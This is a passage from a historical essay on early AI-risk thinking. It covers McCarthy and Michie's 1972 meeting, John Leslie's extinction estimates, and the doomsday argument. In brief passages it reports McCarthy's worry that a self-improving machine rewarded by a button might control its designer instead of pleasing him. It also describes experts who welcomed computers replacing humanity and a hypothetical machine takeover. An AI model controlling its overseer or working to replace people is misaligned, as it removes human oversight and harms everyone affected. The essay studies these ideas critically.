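The proposed remedies were mostly technical. Michie's article mentions auditing procedures for computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. The group suggested that the state might monitor and control access to large databases to guard against the megalomaniacs. According to Powell, the group's members largely refused to consider whether the dangers were a reason to limit their own research.

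At the end they all signed a short conclusion. They acknowledged that computer science and automation were having increasingly important social consequences, but recommended no action, on the grounds that machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree".

### Whether it was too early

McCarthy had told Michie in April 1972 what he planned to say at the meeting. He thought people could probably write programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but that this would need fundamental discoveries, perhaps by someone of the stature of Newton or Einstein. He thought it might take five years or five hundred. He did not expect a period in which robots and people were equals, because a program as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent as soon as somebody ran it on the next generation of computers.

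None of this worried McCarthy much. He thought robots would want freedom or power only if somebody programmed human motives into them, and that it was easier and more useful to build machines that told people how to achieve their goals. He made an exception for systems that improved themselves in ways their designers did not understand. If a designer rewarded such a machine by pressing a button, the machine might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. McCarthy considered existing work of this kind too primitive to be dangerous.

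He concluded that policy could wait because people who knew enough to build such a machine would also know much more about the consequences of using it, and could ask the machine for advice. He attended the conference, though he doubted it would be worth anyone's time.

Waiting to understand a technology before making rules for it has some merit, but the argument fits badly with McCarthy's own forecast, because someone who thinks the machine could arrive in five years can't be confident of having time to prepare. Advice from a superhuman machine is also useful only if people can already trust it, which is the condition Good attached to his last invention.

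Powell mainly criticizes the participants for claiming that 1972 was "too early" to speculate about the effects of their research, a claim Powell calls "disingenuous". They were happy to speculate when they filled in questionnaires and listed dangers, and McCarthy's argument for delay depended on a confident prediction that AI would help people choose better policies. Powell attributes the delay partly to such beliefs and partly to fear for research funding.

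Most of the evidence about money concerns Michie. In April 1971 he planned a meeting about threats, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's image of themselves, under the title "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". By the time it took place, "responsibility" in the title had become "implications" and the agenda also included benefits. Meanwhile the mathematician James Lighthill had been preparing a report for the British government's research funders, in which he advised them to move money away from building robots and was especially critical of Michie's work. The timing suggests a connection, but Powell says only that the report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities, and leaves the participants' motives to further research.

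The charge of inconsistency is partly right. People who have just listed dangers can hardly maintain that it is too early to think about them. But a person can consistently name a danger and believe that nobody yet knows how to prevent it, which was closer to McCarthy's position. Powell's quotation "too early to speculate" comes from a 2016 book by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, which also wrongly states that McCarthy refused to attend. McCarthy speculated freely to Michie in April, but he wanted to postpone policy.

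McCarthy held the same view a year later in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum on the state of the science, which he thought any government funding policy had to take into account. He wrote that people could stop AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain by building a machine they could not control. He thought little could be done yet, because methods of control should be based on a better understanding of intelligence. He also called progress in AI theory "disappointingly slow" and warned that nobody could promise high intelligence by a given date. He would probably have written more optimistically if his chief concern had been to protect his budget.

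The poll also gives some support to the participants' stated reason. Of the 63 people who answered the timeline question, only one expected human-level machines within ten years, and 26 expected them to take more than fifty. If the men at the villa thought roughly the same, they had grounds for believing there was plenty of time. Balfour, who was a banker and had no research grant to lose, also doubted whether the time was right for such an exercise.

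Michie, whose funding was under the most direct threat, wanted to continue. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for it among the others. He then tried to arrange a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai, and invited a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He planned it for 1974, then 1975 and 1976, but never found enough money or enough people willing to come.

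## John Leslie's 30 percent

In *The End of the World* (1996), John Leslie, a philosophy professor at the University of Guelph in Ontario, gave a percentage for how likely humans are to die out from any cause over the next five centuries. His question was broader than the one put to Michie's respondents, who could only choose among three words.

The 30 percent comes from one cautious sentence, in which Leslie "feels inclined to say" that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries is "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, quoted it in his review for Times Higher Education.

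The 30 percent figure is 100 percent minus Leslie's 70 percent chance of survival. If 70 percent was the highest chance Leslie would consider, 30 percent was the lowest risk, and his real estimate may have been higher. But 70 percent may have been his best guess, and he may have written "as high as" because the number pleased him. Later writers have read it both ways. Joy, in Wired, reported a risk of "at least 30 percent", and Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of such estimates, also recorded it as a minimum. Bostrom (2009) gave a flat 30 percent. Joy and Bostrom dropped the "perhaps", though Aird quotes Leslie's wording in a note.

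Quoting the 30 percent alone also loses Leslie's tone. He offered the figure as good news, and Bracewell found it a relief after so many pages of gloom. In its description of the book, the publisher, Routledge, asks whether we are in imminent danger of extinction and answers, "Yes, we probably are". This doesn't strictly contradict Leslie, because people in danger often survive, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that he thought humanity more likely than not to last another five hundred years.

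### Where computers stand on the list

In shortened form, Leslie's 23 numbered dangers and the risks he added from philosophy are:

| Group | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Already well recognised | Nuclear war; biological war; chemical war; loss of the ozone layer; greenhouse warming; pollution; disease |
| Often unrecognised, natural | Volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other huge explosions in space; unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
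| Often unrecognised, man-made | Unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; some other technology that people had come to depend on; a new big bang made in a laboratory; a phase transition that destroys everything; extraterrestrials; something unknown |
| From philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

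Negative utilitarianism is the view that morality is about reducing suffering, which seems to favour a world with nobody in it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off, as rival states may in an arms race.

Leslie lists computers fourth among the nine man-made disasters, between nanotechnology and a catch-all entry for other technologies. Their position probably means little, since the same group includes annihilation by extraterrestrials. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, complained that Leslie piled up his scenarios "without much attention to order or plausibility". Leslie also put computers among the risks people often fail to recognise, which is more informative than their position in the list, while nuclear war and disease were already familiar.

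The entries include gradual decline as well as sudden catastrophe. Reilly reports Leslie's calculation that a world with Germany's birth rate would have no people left by 2400, well within the five centuries, even if no war, epidemic or machine contributed.

Leslie does not appear to have given a separate figure for computers. Bracewell writes that Leslie tried to estimate the probabilities of his scenarios and repeatedly judged the risks to be high, but the list in the review has no numbers. Reilly considered the individual risks impossible to quantify. Aird sorts estimates by type of danger and includes Leslie's only under total risk. The oldest estimate in Aird's section on AI dates from 2008. However, Aird notes that he had not read Leslie's book.

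### What Leslie feared from computers

In February 1996, a month before the book was due, Leslie summarised its argument in a newspaper article. One danger he described was a "grey goo calamity", in which tiny self-copying machines get out of control. He thought this was probably two or three centuries away, and that full-sized computers, not highly miniaturised ones, posed "the main threat in the near future".

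Leslie was almost certainly using that phrase to compare large computers with the minute ones that the grey goo would carry, though out of context it seems to rank computers above nuclear war. He had opened his survey of dangers with nuclear war, and he gave much more space to environmental damage than to computers of any size.

He mentioned nuclear weapons first. He wrote that computers controlled them to a degree that the public was not allowed to know. The book covers this in more detail, and John Allemang, who reviewed it for the Canadian magazine Quill and Quire, found its material on false alarms in military detection systems thorough and up to date. A computer does not need to be intelligent to start a war by mistake, so this danger already existed and did not depend on progress in AI. But the bombs would kill people, rather than the computers, and a nuclear war might well leave survivors.

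Leslie also worried that increasingly important information systems might break down catastrophically. He didn't explain in the article how this would lead to extinction, and it is hard to see how a breakdown alone could. A long failure of the systems that distribute food and power might kill an enormous number of people, but everybody managed without computers until the 1940s, and many farmers still did in 1996.

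His remaining worry, the only part of the entry that resembles later fears about AI, was that machines would replace people. He reported that people working on AI often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several of them suggested that it might then be good for computers to replace absolutely everyone, because computers could be happier, longer-lived and cleverer. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this. Leslie added that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves", but did not say why they would want to.

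Good and Vinge had mainly feared that people would lose control of their machines, but Leslie was at least as concerned that people would build their replacements on purpose. He did not name the experts in the article, but Moravec's views fit his description. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Moravec alongside Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, whose views also fit. In their book *Beyond Humanity*, Paul and Cox predicted that a "better and more competitive organism" would crowd people out. Most people would call that extinction, but Paul and Cox denied that humanity would end, and said that only "its physical existence as a biological life form" would.

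Leslie objected that it was "far from clear" that computers, however clever, would ever be truly conscious. Without consciousness, he argued, they could not have lives worth living. This is close to Good's point about a "zombie world", and it is a strong reply to anyone who welcomes the replacement of humans because machines would be happier. If the enthusiasts were wrong about consciousness, replacing humans would leave nobody able to enjoy the future.

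Leslie raised only a doubt, though, and an enthusiast could accept it and still favour replacement. Suppose she thinks that machines have an even chance of being conscious and that, if they are, their lives will be three times as good as ours. On a simple expected-value calculation, a machine's life is then worth one and a half human lives. But even she has no reason to hurry, because people could still hand over to machines after they understood consciousness better, whereas they could not undo their own extinction.

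The objection concerns how bad replacement would be, but Leslie connected this to how likely it is by treating bad philosophy as a danger in itself. He thought it might lie behind the enthusiasm for replacement, and he criticised philosophers who taught that people who will never exist cannot have a right to be born. On that view, nobody is wronged if the human race ends. People who believed this would presumably do less to prevent extinction, whether by computers or anything else. Leslie conceded that such doctrines were a threat only "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". Reilly nevertheless thought Leslie's discussion of ethics by far the most valuable part of the book.

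### Five percent, 30 percent and 40 percent

The article contains two other estimates. Leslie was at first inclined to put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 percent. He raised this to 40 percent after considering the doomsday argument, originated by the cosmologist Brandon Carter, that our place in the order of human births should raise our estimate of the risk of early extinction. He wrote that humans might have "little more than a half chance" of surviving the next 500 years.

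Leslie called the 5 percent a "guesstimate" but insisted he had reasons for it. The Soviet Union had collapsed but its bombs remained, and the danger of accidental war might be higher than ever. Gene splicing could produce new diseases for use as weapons, and an aggressor's own vaccine might fail. Warming could release methane from the land and the seabed, which would cause more warming and release more methane. Experiments in high-energy physics might destroy the Earth, or even the galaxy. But he did not say how much any of these dangers contributed, so nobody can check how he reached 5 percent.

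Some of his examples also fall well short of extinction. He pointed out that when myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed 998 of every 1,000 infected rabbits, and asked whether something similar might happen to people. If a disease that deadly had infected everyone in 1996, when the world's population was about 5.7 billion, some 11 million people would have survived.

The book's 30 percent might leave out the doomsday argument, like the 5 percent, or already include it, like the 40 percent. In a footnote to his Wired essay, Joy reads it as leaving the argument out, and says Leslie notes that the probability of extinction is "substantially higher" for anyone who accepts the argument. Bostrom, however, describes the 30 percent as "partly based on" the argument.

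Joy supports his reading with a quotation in which Leslie explains that the doomsday argument doesn't produce an estimate itself and only gives people a reason to revise the ones they already have. *Apocalypse not just now*, a hostile review of the book in the London Review of Books, describes the argument the same way. But this doesn't settle whether the 30 percent is Leslie's estimate before or after such a revision.

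Leslie's figures in the article favour Bostrom's reading. On Joy's reading, Leslie published two different starting estimates in the same year, 5 percent and 30 percent. In the article, the doomsday argument raised his estimate from 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) to 40 percent (odds of 2 to 3), multiplying the odds by nearly 13. The same multiplication would raise 30 percent to about 84 percent, which Leslie could hardly have believed while telling newspaper readers that humanity had slightly more than a half chance of surviving.

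On Bostrom's reading, the book and the article differ by only ten percentage points, which is not much for a guess. If 70 percent was an upper limit on the chance of survival, the two estimates are consistent, because the article's 60 percent is below that limit.

Leslie's later work gives this reading some further support. The abstract of *Risking human extinction* (1999) lists much the same dangers, including "computers replacing humans entirely". It concludes that humans may well have "a good chance" of surviving the next five centuries, even taking into account those dangers and "Carter's disturbing argument". In the gloomier abstract of *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), Leslie thought it safe to conclude that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high". This is a different question, since people might survive another five centuries without leaving Earth.

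The 30 percent probably takes the doomsday argument into account. Joy's reading still deserves some weight, because he cited particular pages of the book and the sentence that gives the 70 percent figure does not mention the argument.

The difference matters to anyone who rejects the doomsday argument. If Leslie reached 30 percent before applying it, they can keep the whole figure as his judgement of the dangers. If the 30 percent includes it, they should go back to something like 5 percent, because most of the figure would then have come from reasoning about the order of human births rather than from what Leslie knew about bombs, germs or computers.

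### Bracewell's objection

Bracewell thought that Leslie should have calculated his total. After a long and technical discussion of risk, Leslie had declined to combine the separate probabilities and had told readers "merely what he feels inclined to say". His stated reason was that the "estimated total risk of Doom Soon cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Bracewell replied that actuaries deal with this problem all the time. People face several risks of death, each with its own probability, and an actuary can combine them into a yearly risk and an average survival time.

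Leslie was right that simply adding probabilities can give an absurd answer. Two dangers that each carry a 60 percent risk of extinction would add up to 120 percent. But humanity survives only if it escapes every danger, so the correct method, for dangers that are independent of one another, is to multiply the chances of escape and subtract the result from 1:

P(extinction) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

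Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of extinction from each danger over the same period. Two risks of 60 percent give 1 − (0.4 × 0.4), or 84 percent. The total cannot exceed 100 percent, however many dangers someone includes. So Leslie's reason for not combining the risks, as Bracewell reports it, is a poor one.

When the risks are small, the rule gives nearly the same answer as addition. Ten hypothetical risks of 0.5 percent each combine to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 percent, compared with 5 percent by addition. Leslie could therefore have reached his first estimate from ten dangers that each seemed remote. If all 23 of his numbered dangers were equally likely to end the human race, each would need a risk of about 0.2 percent for a total of 5 percent, or about 1.5 percent for a total of 30 percent. Leslie never suggested that his dangers were equally likely, so these figures are not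 estimates of the risk from computers.

The rule would have forced him to give a number for each entry, and readers could then have changed the ones they disagreed with. Someone who thought computers harmless could have set that entry to zero and recalculated the total. He would also have published a figure in 1996 for "disasters connected with computers", although it would have covered accidental nuclear war as well as AI. Because the total would have come from the dangers alone, readers could have seen how much the doomsday argument added to it.

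The rule could not have improved the guesses. Leslie's list includes "something-we-know-not-what" twice, once among the natural disasters and once among the man-made ones. Actuaries work from tables of deaths, and no such table exists for an unknown danger. Suppose someone adds an unknown danger with a risk of 10 percent to the ten invented risks of 0.5 percent. The total rises from 4.9 percent to 14.4 percent, and about two-thirds of it now comes from the entry they know least about.

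Leslie's dangers are also not independent. A faulty computer might start a nuclear war, and a nuclear war might damage the ozone layer and spread disease. Such links can make the rule's answer too high. If the ten invented risks could only happen together, after one great war, the total would be 0.5 percent instead of 4.9 percent. The links can also make the answer too low. Humanity might survive a war or an epidemic alone but not both together, and the list has no entry for the combination. Correcting for this would require estimating the links, but 23 dangers form 253 pairs, and each pair would need another guess.

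Bracewell's average survival time would have been even less useful, because Leslie did not expect the risk to stay constant. If the 30 percent risk is spread evenly over five centuries, it comes to about 0.07 percent a year, as Aird calculates. At that rate, humanity would survive for an average of about 1,400 more years. But Leslie saw grey goo as a danger for later centuries, and he thought that if people survived a little longer, they would probably begin to spread across the galaxy, where most disasters could not reach all of them.

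If humanity has a 30 percent chance of dying out within five centuries and a 70 percent chance of lasting a million years, its average survival time is about 700,000 years. Almost anyone who saw only that average would be reassured, despite the 30 percent chance of early extinction.

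## The doomsday argument and its effect on Leslie's figure

Leslie raised his estimate from 5 percent to 40 percent because of an argument about when in human history we happen to live. Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and Leslie first set it out in print in 1989, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* (2002), a guide to research on the far future. The Princeton astrophysicist Richard Gott published a different version in 1993.

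### From an urn to the human race

In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) explains the reasoning with two urns that look the same. One holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards. A man picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing it was one in ten if he picked the small urn and one in a million if he picked the large one. He should now be 99.999 percent sure that he has the small urn.

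Carter and Leslie apply the same reasoning to births. About 60 billion humans have been born so far, so a person alive today has a birth rank of roughly 60 billion. That rank is unremarkable if humanity ends after 100 billion births, but falls within the first 0.06 percent if it ends after 100 trillion. Someone who treats their rank like the number on a randomly drawn ball should therefore take it as evidence that the total is small. The argument relies on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your "reference class", the group whose members you might have turned out to be.

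Leslie preferred to say that we should be reluctant to think ourselves exceptional. This is slightly misleading, because the argument depends on how probable the draw was on each hypothesis, not on whether it looks typical. Mark Greenberg, who reviewed Leslie's book for the London Review of Books, points out that if an urn contains either 20 or 40 names and yours comes out twentieth, this favours 20 names, even though twentieth is in the middle of 40.

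### The calculation

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. To update the odds of one hypothesis against another, multiply them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if extinction is early) ÷ P(evidence if it is late)

Suppose someone starts from Leslie's 5 percent chance of early extinction, which is odds of 1 to 19. She thinks that 10¹¹ humans will ever have been born if extinction comes early and 10¹⁴ if it does not (both totals are invented for illustration). On the self-sampling assumption, the probability of having her particular birth rank is 1 in 10¹¹ in the first case and 1 in 10¹⁴ in the second. The first probability is 1,000 times the second, so the odds of early extinction become 1,000 to 19, or about 98 percent. Bostrom gets the same answer from the same starting point with totals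 of 200 billion and 200 trillion.

The answer depends heavily on how many people a long future would contain. These results all start from 5 percent and assume 10¹¹ births if extinction is early:

| Total births if extinction is not early | Odds multiplied by | Probability of early extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10 | 34% |
| 10¹² or 10¹⁴, equally likely | 20 | 51% |
| 10¹⁴ | 1,000 | 98% |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,000,000 | 99.998% |

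The second row shows why it is risky to reason with only two hypotheses. Our birth rank would be much less surprising in a future of a trillion people than in one of 100 trillion. If these two futures start out equally likely, the trillion-person future ends up with nearly half of the total probability and the larger one with less than 1 percent, so early extinction has only about an even chance.

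The starting estimate matters as much as the multiplier. Someone who first put the risk of early extinction at one in a million would raise it to only one in a thousand after the same thousandfold shift.

### Gott's version

Gott's version does not depend on a list of dangers. He assumed that if nothing is special about the moment when you observe something, you are equally likely to be seeing it at any point in its lifetime. There is then a 95 percent chance that between 2.5 and 97.5 percent of that lifetime has passed, which means that the time remaining is between one thirty-ninth of the time already passed and 39 times as long.

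Gott had seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. By the same reasoning, there was a 50 percent chance that it would stand for another one-third to three times its age, or roughly three to 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Sober (2003) reports in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* that the 95 percent range for a human race 200,000 years old is 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

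On Gott's assumption, the chance that something of age A ends within the next Y years is Y ÷ (A + Y). If the human race is 200,000 years old, its chance of ending within the next 500 years is 500 ÷ 200,500, or about 0.25 percent, a twentieth of the estimate that Leslie started from. But Bostrom thinks the rule must be applied to births instead of years, because the population has grown so much. At about 130 million births a year, the next five centuries would add 65 billion people to the 60 billion already born, and the chance of extinction in that time would be 65 ÷ 125, or 52 percent. Both percentages follow from the rule, though neither figure is Gott's.

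The two clocks give different results because using elapsed time assumes that the present is a random moment, while counting births assumes that we are random people. Greenberg notes that a person found at a random time is more likely to live in a period of low population than a person picked at random from everybody. The two assumptions cannot both be true of a population that has grown as fast as ours.

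A more basic problem with Gott's rule is that it ignores everything else a person knows. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagines a terrorist who has a truck full of explosives and plans to destroy Stonehenge that night. It would be silly for him to forecast Stonehenge's future from its age. Gott could restrict the rule to cases where we know nothing relevant, but we know a good deal about humanity's prospects, so the rule would not apply to them. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, also found the derivation faulty. In a reply to critics, Gott explained that he had assumed a particular vague prior, so his version does include a starting belief, but that belief takes no account of bombs, germs or computers.

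### Why Leslie stopped at 40 percent

Leslie's move from 5 to 40 percent multiplies the odds by only about 12.7, far less than his own illustrations imply. In the article that gave both percentages, he wrote that about one in ten of all humans born so far is still alive. If the race died out soon, roughly a tenth of all humans would have lived when we do. If it lasted much longer, the share might be one in 10,000, and if it colonised the galaxy, less than one in ten million. A tenth is 1,000 times the first of these shares and at least a million times the second. Multiplying the odds by these ratios would raise a 5 percent risk to 98 percent and more than 99.99 percent, respectively.

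Leslie could have calculated 40 percent if he had expected a long future to bring the total number of births to only 1.27 trillion. He mentions no such total, and it would be oddly low for someone who took galactic colonies seriously.

More likely, he did not think the argument applied at full strength. In the abstract of *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument* (1997), Leslie accepts that the argument is weaker if the world is indeterministic, meaning that the present does not determine the future. In that case there may not yet be any "fact of the matter" about how many humans will ever have lived.

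Indeterminism might weaken the doomsday argument. Suppose a man draws ball number 7 from an urn of ten balls, and only then does somebody toss a coin to decide whether to add another 999,990. The draw is no evidence of how the coin will land, because the extra balls were not there to be drawn and nothing had yet settled whether they would be. If the length of human history depends on events as open as that toss, our birth rank is no evidence of it either. But Leslie thought the argument still worked against anyone who believed that a long future was "as good as determined", so indeterminism reduces its force without removing it.

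Bostrom rejects this qualification in a footnote to *The Doomsday Argument* but gives no reason. One possible reason is that a subjective probability measures what a person knows, and a person can know as little about how an unseen coin has landed as about how an untossed coin will land. Leslie kept to his view and went a little further in the abstract of *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), writing that the argument may be unable to deliver "a strongly pessimistic conclusion" in a world that is not deterministic.

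Leslie never calculated in print how large a discount this implies. Someone who is 38 percent confident that the argument applies in full, and otherwise thinks it has no force, would take a weighted average of 98 percent and 5 percent and arrive at about 40. But the newspaper article does not mention indeterminism, so the link between this qualification and the 40 percent is an inference. Leslie's figure is a judgement influenced by the argument, not calculated from it. The same is true of the 30 percent in his book, if it takes the argument into account.

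### Whether anybody is a random human

Greenberg's main objection is that we were not selected the way a ball is drawn from an urn. The inference from ball 7 works only if every ball in the urn was equally likely to be drawn and both possible urns contained a ball 7. He thinks the human case cannot meet both conditions. If you could have been any one of 100 trillion people, you would probably not have existed if only 100 billion people ever lived. If the first 100 billion people would have been the same whatever happened later, you were always going to be one of them, so your early rank is unsurprising on either hypothesis.

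In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* (2002), another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom replies that the argument requires only a claim about how confident you should be of having a particular rank under each hypothesis, not a physical lottery or a "time-travelling stochastic stork". *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) defends the same position with the example of a game show contestant who must guess which of three doors hides a prize. The contestant can reasonably assign each door a probability of one third without believing that anybody chose the door at random.

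This answers the point about the stork, but the contestant doesn't know where the prize is, whereas everyone who considers the doomsday argument has always known roughly when they live. Bostrom tried to construct a case in which people lack that knowledge and would have to accept the argument once they gained it. He imagined a universe with a million similar species, so that people could not tell where they came in the order of all observers. The case failed because they would still know their rank among humans, and Bostrom admitted that this left an unresolved problem that sceptics could use. Sober objects instead that Gott and Leslie both make assumptions about sampling that are empirical and can be tested like any others.

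People also object that a Cro-Magnon could have used the argument and would have been badly wrong. Bostrom replies, convincingly, that a good method can still give the wrong answer to the few who come early. If every human who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of all humans, 90 percent will be right.

### Who belongs in the urn

The argument needs a reference class, and it is unclear whether that should be humans, the whole genus *Homo*, or every intelligent being anywhere. Leslie thought that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on" the choice, at least for the next few centuries. He expected those centuries to be heavily populated if no disaster came, and thought it unlikely that people would by then have transferred human thought to machines in a way that led people to call the machines human. Bostrom replied that many people who had studied the question, including Moravec,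 expected machines with human-level thought much sooner.

Leslie also thought that people could choose the reference class to suit their question. Someone interested in the future of two-armed humans could leave out three-armed descendants, and someone interested in both could include them. Bostrom showed that this freedom can lead to two different answers to the same question. Suppose that the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. A person who puts the chance of that happening before 2100 at 25 percent will get one answer if she applies the argument to all humans and another if she applies it only to those who know about the discovery. Leslie's remedy was to adjust the starting probability to fit the class, but this person's starting probability is her actual opinion about the dangers, which is the same in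 both cases.

Brewer and colleagues maintain that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is at least as large as the group the question concerns. This condition rules out the DNA class for a question about all humans. They show that widening the class from *Homo sapiens* to the whole genus only multiplies the result by the fraction of the genus that is *Homo sapiens*, which one can treat as another unknown. Their case so far rests on intuition, and they leave a formal theory for later.

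It also depends on what a person believes about that fraction. Suppose, as an extreme example, we knew that the class contained exactly 100 trillion beings besides humans. The total would then be about 100 trillion if humanity died out early and 200 trillion if it did not. The odds would rise by a factor of 2 instead of 1,000, and 5 percent would become only 9.5 percent. Brewer and colleagues warn that beliefs about such fractions and totals are usually connected, and here the connection removes almost the whole effect.

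Bostrom had described a case in which the doomsday argument has no effect. If we knew of a million civilisations with 200 billion people each and another million with 200 trillion each, we should first expect to belong to a large one, since most people do. Finding ourselves early in our civilisation would then exactly cancel that expectation and return us to our original estimate of 5 percent. But this requires knowing the proportions. If we only suspect that other civilisations exist, the argument suggests that short-lived ones are more common than we thought, so it still raises our estimate of the risk.

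### More people, more chances to exist

Many critics think the argument leaves out the evidence of your own existence. A history with a thousand times as many people seems to offer a thousand times as many chances of being born, so the fact that you exist should favour the longer history. The general principle, that one's existence favours hypotheses with more observers, is called the self-indication assumption.

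In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), Kopf, Krtouš and Page, three physicists then at the University of Alberta, showed that the effect of existing at all and the effect of birth rank cancel exactly. They compared histories to roads. Suppose one road has ten houses and another has a thousand. A house picked at random from all 1,010 is a hundred times likelier to be on the long road. But a house picked from the short road is a hundred times likelier to be the seventh from the north end than one picked from the long road. Learning that the house is the seventh therefore makes the odds even, since each road has exactly one seventh house. In the worked example about extinction, the fact of existing lowers the odds of early extinction from 1:19 to 1:19,000, and the birth rank raises them back to 1:19.

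Kopf and colleagues say that the doomsday argument is unnecessary if a person starts with the probabilities of different histories, without assuming in advance that the history includes them. They do not claim to have refuted the argument. Leslie based his 5 percent on bombs, diseases and the climate, so it looks like that kind of estimate, and on their view it should have stayed at 5 percent.

Leslie had already considered and rejected this objection. He wrote that we were never "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", so we cannot say that a larger total population would have given us a better chance of existing. Greenberg thought this reply was inconsistent, because Leslie himself treated us as people who could have lived at a different point in history.

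Bostrom's objection, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, has been more influential. He imagines physicists preparing an experiment to decide between two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers in the universe as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because our existence already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. By the same reasoning, anyone could be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers just by noticing their own existence. Few people will accept this. The doomsday argument also tries to settle a factual question by reasoning alone, so people who find the philosopher's claim absurd might well find the doomsday argument absurd too.

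Brewer and colleagues avoid the cancellation and keep the doomsday effect. Their imaginary reasoner, Alice, treats everything she knows as evidence, including her birth rank. Any history long enough to reach that rank has exactly one place for her, so a longer history gives her no extra chance of existing. They then multiply by the chance of selecting her from all N humans, 1 in N, so the doomsday argument holds. The statistician Radford Neal had proposed a method that omits this last step and leaves the original odds unchanged. Brewer and colleagues object that Neal's method would make Alice presumptuous about alien life, because with the vague prior they use, her existence alone would leave her 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

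They describe the doomsday effect as modest, which is true for someone with strong independent evidence about how long humanity will last. But a factor of 1,000 is large for someone whose only evidence is a guess like Leslie's.

### Bostrom's reason for rejecting the argument

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wrote that the argument might be sound in theory but that our situation does not meet some of the conditions for applying it. He explains this most fully with a thought experiment about beards in *Observation Selection Theory* (2002), a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*.

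A coin toss can illustrate the doomsday argument. If a fair coin lands tails, a machine creates one man, with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men, one with a black beard and one with a white. It is dark at first, so no one can see his beard. When the lights come on, a man who sees that his beard is black might reason that this was certain on tails and had only an even chance on heads, so tails is now twice as likely as heads. The man with the black beard represents the people of our own time, who exist either way, and the man with the white beard represents people who will exist only if there is a longer future.

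Bostrom's solution is to let the reference class change with what a person knows. Once the lights are on, the black-bearded man knows the colour of his beard, and he may compare himself only with people who know that theirs is black. Everyone in that class sees a black beard however the coin lands, so he learns nothing about the coin from seeing his own. Similarly, people who know they live early in history may leave later people out of their class, which removes the shift towards early extinction. This solution doesn't require the self-indication assumption.

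A class can't be too narrow, because if people compared themselves only with observers who had exactly the same evidence, some scientific theories would become untestable. In a large enough universe, every possible observation is made by someone, if only by mistake, so every theory would predict that someone sees what we see. Bostrom thinks the choice of class within these limits is partly subjective. He concludes that we are "free to reject" the doomsday argument, which is weaker than saying that it is wrong. Two people who agree about every danger could then reach estimates of 5 percent and 98 percent without either being irrational.

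Carter would probably not have accepted this. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (2004), he criticised the physicist Freeman Dyson for rejecting the argument and attributed the rejection to wishful thinking. He thought Dyson drew an artificial distinction between "oneself" and other, plainly comparable observers. A reference class that excludes later people because they know they are later seems open to a similar objection, although Bostrom could reply that the difference in knowledge is real and relevant.

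### No evidence about the cause

Even if one accepts the argument in full, it does not show what would cause extinction. The calculation uses only the number of humans ever born, so it treats a plague, a nuclear war and a hostile machine alike if they would end humanity at the same point. Suppose a person initially puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent, with 1 percent for AI and 4 percent for everything else. If the argument raises the total to Leslie's 40 percent, AI rises to 8 percent and everything else to 32 percent. AI still accounts for a fifth of the risk, so the person has learned nothing about whether it is more dangerous than disease.

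The argument doesn't require a disaster. Carter thought that either a catastrophe, presumably of human making, would cut off our numbers fairly soon, or they would begin an early decline that could be slow and perhaps controlled. A small population could last for millions of years without making our birth rank surprising. Bostrom adds that humans might turn into something that belongs in a different reference class, in which case the argument implies only that the change will come before vastly more humans have been born.

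The doomsday argument's effect on AI risk depends on whether intelligent machines count as members of our class, which Leslie's figure cannot reflect. If they do not, a takeover that kills everyone is no different from a plague that does so. If they do, and they go on to fill the galaxy with minds like their own, the total number of observers is enormous and we are again exceptionally early. The argument would then make such a takeover less probable, and disasters that leave no observers more probable.

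## Ray Kurzweil's "better than even chance" and Bill Joy's essay

Joy gave page numbers for Leslie's estimate but no reference for Kurzweil's, which comes from the epilogue of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Joy had first become alarmed when he read part of this book before publication. Kurzweil was writing about planets in general, and thought that "a planet approaching its pivotal century of computational growth", as the Earth was, had "a better than even chance of making it through". He added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

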